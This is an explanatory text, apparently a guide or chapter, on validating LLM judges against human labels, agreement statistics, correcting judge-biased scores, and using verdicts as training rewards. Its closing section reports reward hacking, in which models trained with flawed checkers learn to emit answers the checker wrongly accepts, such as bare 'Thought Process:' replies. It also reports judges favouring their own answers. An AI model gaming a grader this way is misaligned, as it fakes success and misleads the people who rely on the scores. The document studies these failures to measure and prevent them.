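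Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels, trying at least four different sets of examples, reporting the average and the spread, and including a version without examples. They also suggest correcting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the bias that the examples introduce, but did not test this.

Examples may not help if the judge's own knowledge overrides a rule it already interprets correctly, as happened when GPT-4o was given swapped references. If examples don't improve verdicts on held-out answers, a shorter prompt without them costs less to run and has fewer instructions that could conflict.

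## How is a judge checked against human labels?

Testers find out how often a judge is wrong by having people label a sample of the answers it judged and comparing the two sets of labels. High agreement doesn't always mean the judge is good, because agreement also depends on which answers the testers chose and what the people saw before labeling them.

### The procedure

A careful check has six steps:

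1. Write guidelines that settle common borderline cases, such as whether "1937" is enough when the reference answer is a full date, and give the judge the same rules.
2. Sample answers from every model that the test will score, and record how the sample was chosen.
3. Have at least two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
4. Measure how often the people agree. If they often disagree, revise the guidelines and label again.
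5. Settle the remaining disagreements and compare the judge's verdicts with the final labels.
6. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate, along with the numbers of wrong and right answers behind them.

The third step matters because a person who sees "correct" next to a borderline answer may accept that verdict, which raises agreement without making the judge any better.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) prepared their annotators unusually thoroughly for *Judge's Verdict*, a comparison of 54 judges. The annotators studied example cases, then had to reach 80% accuracy on a pilot of 350 tasks before the main work began. Most checks of short-answer judges are much smaller.

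### Percent agreement, kappa and pi

Percent agreement, written Pₒ, is the share of answers on which the verdict matches the human label. Some matches would happen by chance, so Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi both adjust for the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

kappa or pi = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

As with the kappa figures given earlier, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The two statistics differ only in how they estimate Pₑ. If people accept a share h of the answers and the judge accepts a share j, then

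- for kappa, Pₑ = hj + (1 − h)(1 − j)
- for pi, Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of h and j

In the first section's example of 100 answers, people accepted 70, the judge accepted 69, and they agreed on 87. Pₑ is about 0.576 by either formula, so kappa and pi are both 0.69.

Suppose that 90% of the answers are right and the judge says yes to everything. It agrees with people 90% of the time. For kappa, Pₑ is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is 0. For pi, m is 0.95 and Pₑ is 0.905, so pi is (0.9 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Both statistics show that the judge is useless despite its high percent agreement. The two error rates show this even more clearly, since the judge accepts 100% of the wrong answers and rejects none of the right ones.

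Kappa and pi have a weakness of their own, which is that they depend on how many of the answers are right. Here is one judge, with a false acceptance rate of 10% and a false rejection rate of 5%, on two sets of answers:

| Share of answers that are right | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 95% | 94.8% | 0.61 |

The judge is equally good in both rows, but kappa falls sharply when wrong answers are rare. Many studies use a 1977 scale on which a kappa above 0.80 is "almost perfect" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", so this judge would get a different grade on each set.

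### Agreement on trivia answers

Thakur and colleagues report both percent agreement and Scott's pi for the judges in their 2024 study of TriviaQA answers. An earlier version used kappa, which they replaced because of its theoretical problems. Three people labeled 1,200 answers, and on average each person agreed with the majority vote on 98.5% of them, which corresponds to a pi of 96.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The pi of the best judge, Llama 3 70B, was 8 points lower.

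Part of that gap comes from the way the study measured human agreement. Each person's label counts toward the majority vote, so people agree with the vote more often than with each other. When three people split on a yes-or-no label, one of the three disagrees with the majority, but two of the three pairs disagree. An individual disagreed with the majority on about 1.5% of the answers, so a pair disagreed on about 3%, which implies a pi of about 92. Thakur and colleagues compared the judges with one person's labels, so 92 is the fairer benchmark, and the best judge was about 4 points below it.

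Pi separated the judges much better than percent agreement did. Llama 3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of the answers but had a pi of only 59. Exact match scored 26 points below the human figure in percent agreement and 64 points below it in pi.

The study also found that a judge with more than 90% agreement could still give a tested model a score more than 10 points away from the human one, while judges with a pi above 80 stayed within 5 points. A gap of more than 10 points is impossible if both figures come from the same set of answers, because a judge and a person who disagree on 8 of 100 answers can differ by at most 8 points. The agreement figure is presumably an average over the nine tested models, with much lower agreement on some of them. Testers should therefore calculate agreement separately for each model.

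### What a sample sorted by verdict can show

A quick way to check a judge is to sort the answers by its verdict and read some from each group. Wei and colleagues seem to have chosen the 300 SimpleQA answers mentioned earlier this way, since they read 100 correct, 100 incorrect and 100 not-attempted answers. They say this was not a formal study.

Such a sample shows how many of the accepted answers are wrong. It doesn't directly show how many of the wrong answers the judge accepts, which is the false acceptance rate. To get from one to the other, the tester has to weight each group by its real size. Suppose a judge accepts 800 of 1,000 answers and rejects 200, and people check 100 from each group:

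| Verdict | Labels in the sample of 100 | Scaled up to the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (800 answers) | 95 right, 5 wrong | 760 right, 40 wrong |
| No (200 answers) | 10 right, 90 wrong | 20 right, 180 wrong |

Each yes verdict checked stands for eight answers, and each no verdict checked stands for two. The false acceptance rate is therefore 40 / (40 + 180), or 18%, and the false rejection rate is 20 / (760 + 20), or 2.6%. Without the weights, the tester would get 5 / 95, or 5%, and 10 / 105, or 10%, which would make a lenient judge look strict.

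The same problem affects SimpleQA's check, where two disagreements in 300 labels could be minor for one model's score and serious for another's. Wei and colleagues don't report which two labels they disagreed with. Suppose both were right answers labeled incorrect, so that 2% of all "incorrect" labels were mistakes. In the 2024 results, the judge labeled 38.2% of GPT-4o's answers correct and 60.8% incorrect. Those mistakes would be 1.2% of all GPT-4o's answers, so the judge would have rejected about 3% of its right answers. For GPT-4o mini, the judge labeled only 8.6% correct and 90.5% incorrect, so the same 2% would mean it rejected about 17% of the right answers.

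### How many answers are enough?

If a judge makes no errors in a check of 100 cases, its true error rate could still be about 3%. The chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true error rate, and this is about 5% when p is 3% and n is 100. In general, when a check finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence, though this approximation is less exact for small samples.

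For the false acceptance rate, n is the number of wrong answers in the sample, not the number of all answers. The table shows the highest plausible rate for a judge that correctly rejected every wrong answer in the sample:

| Wrong answers in the sample | Random answers needed if 10% are wrong | Highest plausible false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 26% |
| 30 | 300 | 10% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3% |
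| 300 | 3,000 | 1% |

If a strong model gets 90% of the questions right, a random sample of 100 answers will contain only about 10 wrong ones, so a tester learns very little from it about false acceptances. The solution is to oversample wrong answers. Nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, but most of the ones the judge rejects will be, so it is easy to collect wrong answers that the judge caught.

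The wrong answers that the judge missed are harder to find because they are mixed in with the correct answers it accepted. In the example above, people found 5 wrong answers among 100 accepted ones. With a sample that small, the true share could be from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which puts the false acceptance rate between roughly 7% and 33%. Labeling another 100 rejected answers would hardly narrow this range, so the tester should label more of the accepted ones. It also helps to choose accepted answers that are more likely to be wrong, such as those that a second judge rejected, as long as the tester still samples some of the others and weights each group by its size.

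Several answers to the same question are also weaker evidence about the judge than the same number of answers to different questions. If eight models all answer "Columbus" and the judge wrongly rejects it each time, the tester has found only one problem.

### Four published checks

Published checks differ in how the answers were chosen and what the annotators saw. SimpleQA includes one such check, as does *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), which found that a friendlier style led to more factual errors, also includes one, as does *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which tested answers to questions about long videos.

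| Study | Answers checked | How the researchers chose them | Did annotators see the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 300 | 100 for each label | Not reported |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 235 | At random within groups, defined partly by verdict | Not reported |
| *Why Don't You Know?* | 50 per model and question type | Sampled, with no mention of verdicts | Not reported |
| Lee and colleagues | 600, then 300 | At random, then every answer in one test run | Yes |

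None of the four reports a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate.

Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and two of the researchers labeled the same 235 answers by the same criteria. The two researchers agreed with each other on 95.7% of the answers (kappa 0.92). The judge agreed with one of them on 90.2% (kappa 0.81) and with the other on 86.0% (kappa 0.73). Ibrahim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.82, but this includes the agreement between the two researchers, and the judge's average kappa with them is 0.77.

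These percentages also show how many errors the judge made on clear cases, where the two people agreed. The two people disagreed on 10 answers, and the judge disagreed with the first person on 23 and with the second on 33. Because there are only two possible labels, the judge must have contradicted both people on 23 answers, or about 10% of the 225 on which they agreed, and sided with the first person on all 10 on which they disagreed. Unclear cases therefore don't explain most of the judge's disagreements with people.

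A judge error rate of 10% matters here because warmth training raised the models' measured error rate by only about 7 percentage points on average. If the judge makes the same mistakes on warm and ordinary answers, the comparison is broadly sound. If it wrongly marks warm answers as incorrect more often, some of that increase could come from the judge. The researchers included both kinds of answer in the sample but don't report the judge's agreement with human labels for each kind.

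In *Why Don't You Know?*, one annotator checked the judge, GPT-5, and agreed with it on 98.0% of answers to single-answer questions, 99.3% of answers to questions with several right answers, and 100% of answers to ambiguous questions. The study tested five models, but the check probably covered only three. At 50 answers per model, three models would give 150 answers, and 149 of 150 is 99.3%. Five would give 250, where the closest possible result is 99.2% (248 answers).

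The 100% is less impressive than it sounds, because the models almost always answered ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification. The judge had to tell these two kinds of reply apart, and it labeled only 23 of 2,695 replies as requests for clarification. A judge that always gave the label "answered" would have done nearly as well.

### A low kappa with few confirmed errors

Lee and colleagues showed their annotators the model's answer, the reference answer and the verdict of the judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and asked whether the verdict was right. In a random sample of 600 answers, both annotators called the judge wrong on 2.2%, but kappa between the judge and the annotators was only 0.61.

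The study doesn't give the figures needed to choose between two possible explanations. One is that nearly all the answers had the same label, which lowers kappa even when a judge makes few errors. If 5% of the answers were right, a kappa of 0.61 would mean the annotators disputed about 4% of the verdicts. The other is that many verdicts were disputed by only one of the two annotators. If a third of the answers were right, the same kappa would mean the annotators disputed about 17%.

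In the second check, two annotators reviewed all 300 verdicts from one run of the test. Both accepted the verdict in 278 cases (92.7%), both rejected it in three, and they disagreed with each other in the other 19 (6.3%). The study reports that the annotators upheld 99.0% of the verdicts, which counts a verdict as upheld unless both rejected it. Kappa between the judge and the annotators was 0.91, slightly higher than the 0.87 between the two annotators.

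The annotators worked independently of each other, but they saw the judge's verdicts, so all these figures may be too favorable to the judge. A blind check of even 100 of the answers would have shown how much difference seeing the verdicts made.

Lee and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 for other parts of the study, in which one label was rare. AC1 stays high when nearly all the labels are the same. This is the opposite weakness to kappa's, and no single statistic can replace the two error rates. For two labels, AC1's Pₑ is 2m(1 − m), so the judge that says yes to everything when 90% of the answers are right gets an AC1 of 0.89.

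### Can a judge agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Han and colleagues collected 1,994 answers to questions about documents and had three people score each one as 0, 0.5 or 1. In their October 2025 results, the average kappa between two people was 0.801. The table compares this with some of the 54 judges:

| Judge | Average kappa with people |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.813 |
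| Llama 3 70B | 0.811 |
| *Another person* | *0.801* |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.780 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.720 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.005 |

Newer models did not always agree with people more than older ones did, and Qwen3-30B did better than some much larger models. The scores allowed partial credit, so a judge could agree with people less by being stricter or more generous about half-right answers. The ranking might be different for yes-or-no verdicts.

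Han and colleagues also show why correlation is not enough. A judge that ranks answers much as people do, but scores each one about 0.3 lower, can have a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores and a kappa of only 0.45.

Some judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, which could happen if the judges made fewer mistakes than people did. If two people each label 90% of answers correctly and make independent mistakes, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of answers, while a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 90%. Han and colleagues consider this kind of explanation and the possibility that these judges miss subtleties on which people reasonably differ, but they can't tell from their data which is right.

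A judge counts as "super-consistent" if its kappa is more than one standard deviation above the average for people, and "human-like" if it is within one. This distinction is fragile because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. One judge with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counts as human-like.

### Agreement by type of answer

A single overall figure can also hide the judge's poor performance on one type of question. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, April 2025) reports the correlation of 0.85 between Qwen 2.5 72B and human labels mentioned in the first section, and breaks it down by type of answer. The questions came from four reading tests, and eight models answered each question. One of two researchers labeled each answer after seeing the question, the reference answer and the source text. The study doesn't list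 the judge's verdict among the things the researchers saw.

| Type of answer | Answers | Questions | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 16 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Number | 336 | 42 | 0.899 |
| Name | 464 | 58 | 0.862 |
| Other text | 160 | 20 | 0.862 |
| Place | 240 | 30 | 0.771 |
| Job | 72 | 9 | 0.352 |

Dividing the number of answers by eight shows that the perfect result for dates is based on two questions and the poor result for jobs on nine.

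Answers about people's jobs were hard to grade because people often have several. One question asked what profession Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed actor, screenwriter, director, producer and singer, which the judge accepted and the annotator did not. The judge was also more lenient than the annotator when it accepted "hip hop artist" for a man whom the reference describes as a wrestler, actor and hip hop musician.

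Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 0.72 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B. All these figures leave out 39 of the 200 sampled questions because the researchers found their reference answers were wrong. Excluding them is reasonable when testing whether the judge can match answers, but if the full test still contains such questions, the judge's scores on it will be less accurate than these correlations suggest.

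Ho and colleagues also checked whether judges favor their own answers. They had seven models judge the same answers and counted the cases in which a model accepted its own answer while all six others rejected it. The table gives these as a share of the model's answers that failed exact match, along with the share when at least five of the six rejected the answer:

| Model judging its own answers | All six others said no | At least five of six said no |
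|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | 12.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.1% | 0.3% |

In one case, the question asked for Abigail's nickname, the reference answer was "Abby", and Llama 3.1 8B accepted its own answer, "Abigail".

The study concludes that self-preference is not a problem when the judge has a reference answer. The figures for the two large models support this, but the measure can't separate self-preference from general leniency. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, might accept just as many wrong answers from other models as from itself. A better test would use human labels to compare a judge's false acceptance rate on its own wrong answers with its rate on other models' wrong answers. The comparison by Krumdick and colleagues, described earlier, did find self-preference.

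### Answers on which people disagree

When two people label an answer differently, one of them may have misread it, or the guidelines may not cover the case. Rereading the answer fixes a misreading, but a gap in the guidelines needs a new rule, for example on whether "hip hop artist" is enough when the reference lists three jobs. The tester should add the new rule to the judge's prompt and relabel similar answers, including those on which the two people happened to agree.

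Some cases will remain unclear, and the way a tester handles them changes the result. Suppose that two people label 300 answers and disagree on 20, and that the judge contradicts them on 14 of the other 280:

| Treatment of the 20 disputed answers | Judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 266 of 280, or 95.0% |
| Count the judge as right if either person agrees with it | 286 of 300, or 95.3% |
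| Have a third person decide, and the judge matches half of those decisions | 276 of 300, or 92.0% |
| Count the judge as right only if both people agree with it | 266 of 300, or 88.7% |

The second row is similar to how Lee and colleagues got 99.0%. The last row is too harsh, because no judge could match two people who disagree. Having a third person decide is usually best, since the test needs a label for every answer. That person should not see the judge's verdict either. With only one annotator, as in *Why Don't You Know?*, the test can't show which answers people would dispute, and the judge is scored on how well it matches one person's reading of the rules.

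Testers don't have to rely on any one of these treatments if they publish each person's label with the judge's verdict. Others can then recalculate the error rates under a different rule or use them to correct the test's scores.

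## How do the judge's errors change the reported score?

The judge's two error rates determine how far the reported score will be, on average, from the tested model's true accuracy. Let a be the true accuracy, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − r of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

reported score = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × f

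The table applies this formula to two judges discussed earlier. GPT-4 Turbo had an r of about 4% and an f of about 9% on trivia answers in the 2024 study by Thakur and colleagues. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an r of 19.8% and an f of 2.7% when Feng and colleagues compared its verdicts with the facts.

| True accuracy | Reported with r = 4%, f = 9% | Reported with r = 19.8%, f = 2.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
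| 30% | 35% | 26% |
| 60% | 61% | 49% |
| 90% | 87% | 72% |
| 100% | 96% | 80% |

The first judge scores weak models too high and strong ones too low. Its two kinds of error cancel out when the true accuracy is f / (f + r), or about 69%, where f is the share of wrong answers it accepts and r is the share of correct answers it rejects. For the second judge, the errors cancel out at 12%, so nearly every model gets a score that is too low, and a perfect model gets only 80%.

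Errors also shrink the reported gap between models. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, the reported gap is the true gap times Youden's J, which is 1 − f − r. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. GPT-4 Turbo's J is 0.87, so models with true accuracies of 30% and 90% appear to be about 52 points apart instead of 60. The models keep their order as long as J is positive and the error rates are the same for both.

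### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for a gives

a = (reported score − f) / (1 − f − r)

After correction, a reported score of 87.3% from the first judge becomes (0.873 − 0.09) / 0.87, or 90%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

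Dividing by J also magnifies any mistake in the reported score, by a factor of 1.15 when J is 0.87 and by a factor of 5 when J is 0.2. The corrected accuracy can even fall below zero, which is impossible. For example, it is about −5% if J is 0.87, f is 9% and the reported score is 5%. A negative result means that the assumed f is too high for these answers or that the sample was unlucky.

The tester has to estimate f and r from human labels, and a small sample makes both uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this in the margin of error. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected score is

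[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + a² r(1 − r)/m₁] / J²

where s is the reported score, n is the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the labeled sample. Judging more answers reduces only the first term.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a correction that needs neither error rate. It subtracts the judge's score from the human score on the labeled sample, then adds the difference to the judge's score on the full test. Suppose people accept 179 of 200 labeled answers (89.5%) and the judge accepts 174 (87.0%). The difference is 2.5 points, so a reported score of 87.3% becomes 89.8%.

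If the judge is poor, prediction-powered inference can give a wider confidence interval than the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's verdicts by how well they predict the labels. If they don't predict the labels at all, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the labels.

The next table compares the methods for a model that is 90% accurate, using the first judge's error rates, 4,000 judged answers and 200 more with human labels. The margins follow from the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

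| Method | Average result | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 87.3% | ±1.0 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | 90% | ±4.2 points |
| Inverted formula | 90% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 90% | ±3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 90% | ±2.7 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval usually misses the true accuracy. With correction, the judge's 4,000 verdicts here reduce the margin from 4.2 points to only 2.7 at best, because the 200 labels still limit the precision.

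With a weaker judge, the inverted formula can give a less precise estimate than the labels alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge with two equal error rates improves the estimate. Under that condition, the labels alone are more precise whenever the error rates are above about 15%. If both rates are 5%, the judge helps when the true accuracy is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, was accurate enough to help. Matching short answers to a reference is easier, so more judges should be accurate enough for that task.

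In an example with f = 30%, r = 10% and a reported score of 30%, Lee, Zeng and colleagues report that about 200 labels were enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The corrected accuracy in that example is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't be negative. With the same judge and a reported score of 50%, the variance formula gives an interval 21 points wide for 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900.

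The best mix of right and wrong answers to label depends on the score. For the inverted formula, the ratio of wrong to right answers should be roughly (1/s − 1) × √(f/r). With the first judge, 200 labels should go to about 36 wrong answers and 164 right ones if the reported score is 87%, but to about 147 wrong and 53 right if it is 35%. Oversampling wrong answers is still the way to measure the false acceptance rate itself, but that rate has little effect on a strong model's score.

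### Labels from another model's answers

Labeling is expensive, so testers may want to reuse labels from an older model's answers. Suppose the old model was 50% accurate, the new one is 90% accurate, and the judge has the same error rates on both (r = 4%, f = 9%). The inverted formula still gives 90%, because it takes only the error rates from the old labels. Prediction-powered inference also takes the judge's overall error on the old model's answers, where its score was 2.5 points too high. It subtracts 2.5 from the judge's score for the new model, 87.3%, and gets 84.8%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the inverted formula was the only one of five methods that stayed accurate when the share of right answers changed in this way.

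That advantage disappears if the error rates differ between models. They probably do, because models hedge to different degrees, write answers of different lengths and make mistakes that are easier or harder to notice. Suppose model A is 80% accurate but hedges, so the judge has r = 15% and f = 5% on its answers. Model B is 75% accurate, with r = 4% and f = 9%. The judge reports 69% for A and 74% for B, which reverses their order. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of rates can't restore the order and makes B's false lead larger, because the formula subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same J.

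Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this among biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
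| Inverted formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33, so the shared correction enlarged a lead that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates removed the confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right, but its estimate of the lead was three times too large and its interval excluded the true value. This judge was far worse than those that match short answers well, so errors of this size are unlikely with a good judge and a correct reference, although the problem would have the same direction.

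Fiedler recommends reporting both error rates and J for each model and checking whether J differs between them. Both rates are needed because two equally accurate models can have the same J and still get different scores. If the judge accepts 10% of one model's wrong answers (f) and rejects 5% of its correct ones (r), and these rates are reversed for another model, J is 0.85 for both. But if both models are 80% accurate, the first scores 78% and the second 73%. In Fiedler's mathematics comparison, the models were only 0.3 points apart and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still gave the wrong model a clear lead.

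### Random and systematic errors

A judge makes a random error when its verdict on the same answer varies between runs and happens to be wrong on one of them. It makes a systematic error when it tends to misjudge an answer on every run, for instance because the reference list is missing a correct name.

Random errors by the judge can shift the average reported score, however many questions the test has. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the model's true accuracy is 90%. On average, the judge rejects correct answers to 9% of the questions and accepts wrong answers to 1%, so the reported score is 82%. Running the judge three times on each answer and taking the majority verdict lowers the error rate to 2.8% and raises the reported score to about 88%. If the same 10% of errors are systematic, the judge repeats them in every run and the score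 stays at 82%.

Feng and colleagues separate the judge's random error from its systematic error by comparing each answer's average score over several runs with its human label. The remaining difference is the systematic error. Averaging R independent runs divides the typical size of the random error by √R and leaves the systematic error unchanged.

They also show how a systematic error in one direction can reverse a comparison between ways of estimating a model's confidence. Two models answered questions and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers compared this raw confidence with adjusted versions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A lower score is better.

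The rules selected using exact match scored 0.239 better than raw confidence when exact match graded 141 new answers, but 0.103 worse when human labels were used for the same answers. This happened because exact match, as described in the first section, rejected many right answers but accepted no wrong ones, and every false rejection favored the less confident rule. For example, raw confidence was 1.00 for one right answer that exact match rejected, and an adjusted rule gave 0.72. Labeling that answer "right" gives squared errors of 0 for raw confidence and 0.08 for the adjusted rule, while labeling it "wrong" gives 1 and 0.52.

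If a system gave only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the rules chosen by exact match would withhold 57 more right answers per 100 questions answered, but only 8 more wrong ones.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment on fresh questions. The chosen rule was only 0.017 worse than raw confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Model judges did better than exact match on the first set and picked the same rule as people when all the answers were pooled. But on the fresh questions, judges that saw only the reference answers also picked an adjusted rule, while raw confidence did slightly better under human labels.

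The effect of the errors depended on which answers the judge got wrong, as well as how many. On one group of answers, a judge that scored on a five-point scale chose the wrong rule in every run. When the researchers shuffled its errors among similar answers, it chose the wrong rule only 8% of the time. A judge's error rates alone therefore can't show whether it will choose the wrong rule in this kind of comparison.

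### What voting by several judges can fix

Several different models can correct one another's systematic errors, provided that they make different ones. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, tested the method later renamed CLEV. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B judged first and GPT-3.5 Turbo broke ties, all with reference answers. The table shows each judge's kappa with the majority of three human annotators, for answers written by Llama 3.1 70B:

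| Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| HotpotQA | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The three judges' combined vote did better than any one of them on every set. The judges are old models, and the differences in how they err probably helped. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reject right answers that were worded differently from the reference, while Mistral 7B sometimes ignored the reference and gave a made-up reason for its verdict.

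Voting can't fix a mistake that most of the judges share. For example, if the reference list has only "Cleveland", all three judges may reject "Columbus" even when it is also a correct answer.

Newer judges can share many errors even when they come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral toward another. That task is different from grading answers, and people often disagree about it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

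k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, this is about 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise it above 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the panel reached 77.7% while its best member reached 84.2%, because weaker judges with similar errors outvoted it.

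A tester can tell which case applies by checking the vote against human labels, as with a single judge. If the vote's error rates are no lower than its best judge's, the extra judges only add cost.

### When the judge's version changes

Companies update and retire models, so the people running a test may have to change the judge between one tested model and the next. Suppose the new judge's false rejection rate is 3% instead of 8%, and its false acceptance rate stays at 5%. The reported score of a model with a true accuracy of 90% then rises from 83.3% to 87.8% for the same answers.

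The best recent evidence on version changes comes from essay grading, a different and more subjective task. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. All five changes made the grades noticeably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. One model's provider also withdrew it during the study. Repeated grading made a model's scores more stable, but they were still less accurate than those of a second trained person.

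Sunkavalli suggests regrading a fixed set of essays on a schedule. Regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100. A yes-or-no judge needs a larger set, because each verdict carries less information than a score out of 1,000. In the example above, the new version changes its verdict on 4.5% of the answers. A set of 20 answers would include none of those answers about 40% of the time, and a set of 100 about 1%.

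If the tester has saved the old models' answers, it is simpler to run the new judge on all of them. This makes every model's score comparable without new labels. The tester still needs human labels to find out whether the new judge is more accurate than the old one or only more lenient.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge or another checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. A mistaken verdict therefore rewards a wrong answer or leaves a right one unrewarded.

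A right answer gets an average reward of 1 − r, and a wrong answer gets an average reward of f. The difference is J = 1 − r − f, so the factor that shrinks the gap between two scores also weakens the signal the model learns from. If J is zero, right and wrong answers get the same average reward and the model learns nothing useful.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of false rejections in mathematics, using a rule-based checker instead of a model judge. Of 226,000 answers that the checker rejected, 38.5% were right according to two language models. People checked 200 of the answers that the models considered right and disagreed on one. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that were rejected.

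The training method compares each answer with the others to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question whose answers all get the same reward. Early in training, the checker found no right answer among eight attempts on 50% of the questions, while the two language models found none on 35%. The 15% that only the checker marked entirely wrong were mostly hard questions that the model had just begun to answer correctly, which makes them especially useful for training.

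Xu and colleagues then trained a small model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, the trained model's result is 51.82 with the original checker and 54.46 with the false rejections corrected. Because the small model rechecks only rejected answers, it can't remove false acceptances and may add some.

Random errors in the reward mostly slow learning down. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.9% on a mathematics test when trained with correct rewards and 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. Llama 3.1 8B, however, collapsed when 30% were reversed. In tests on code, false acceptances did somewhat more damage than false rejections for the same J.

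Systematic false acceptances are more dangerous, because a model in training can learn to produce the answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues, also cited in the survey, used a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a judge that tended to accept replies with a typical opening for a line of reasoning, and eventually 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". Such replies are rare in an ordinary test, so accepting them would hardly change the score, and a false acceptance rate measured before training would give little warning.
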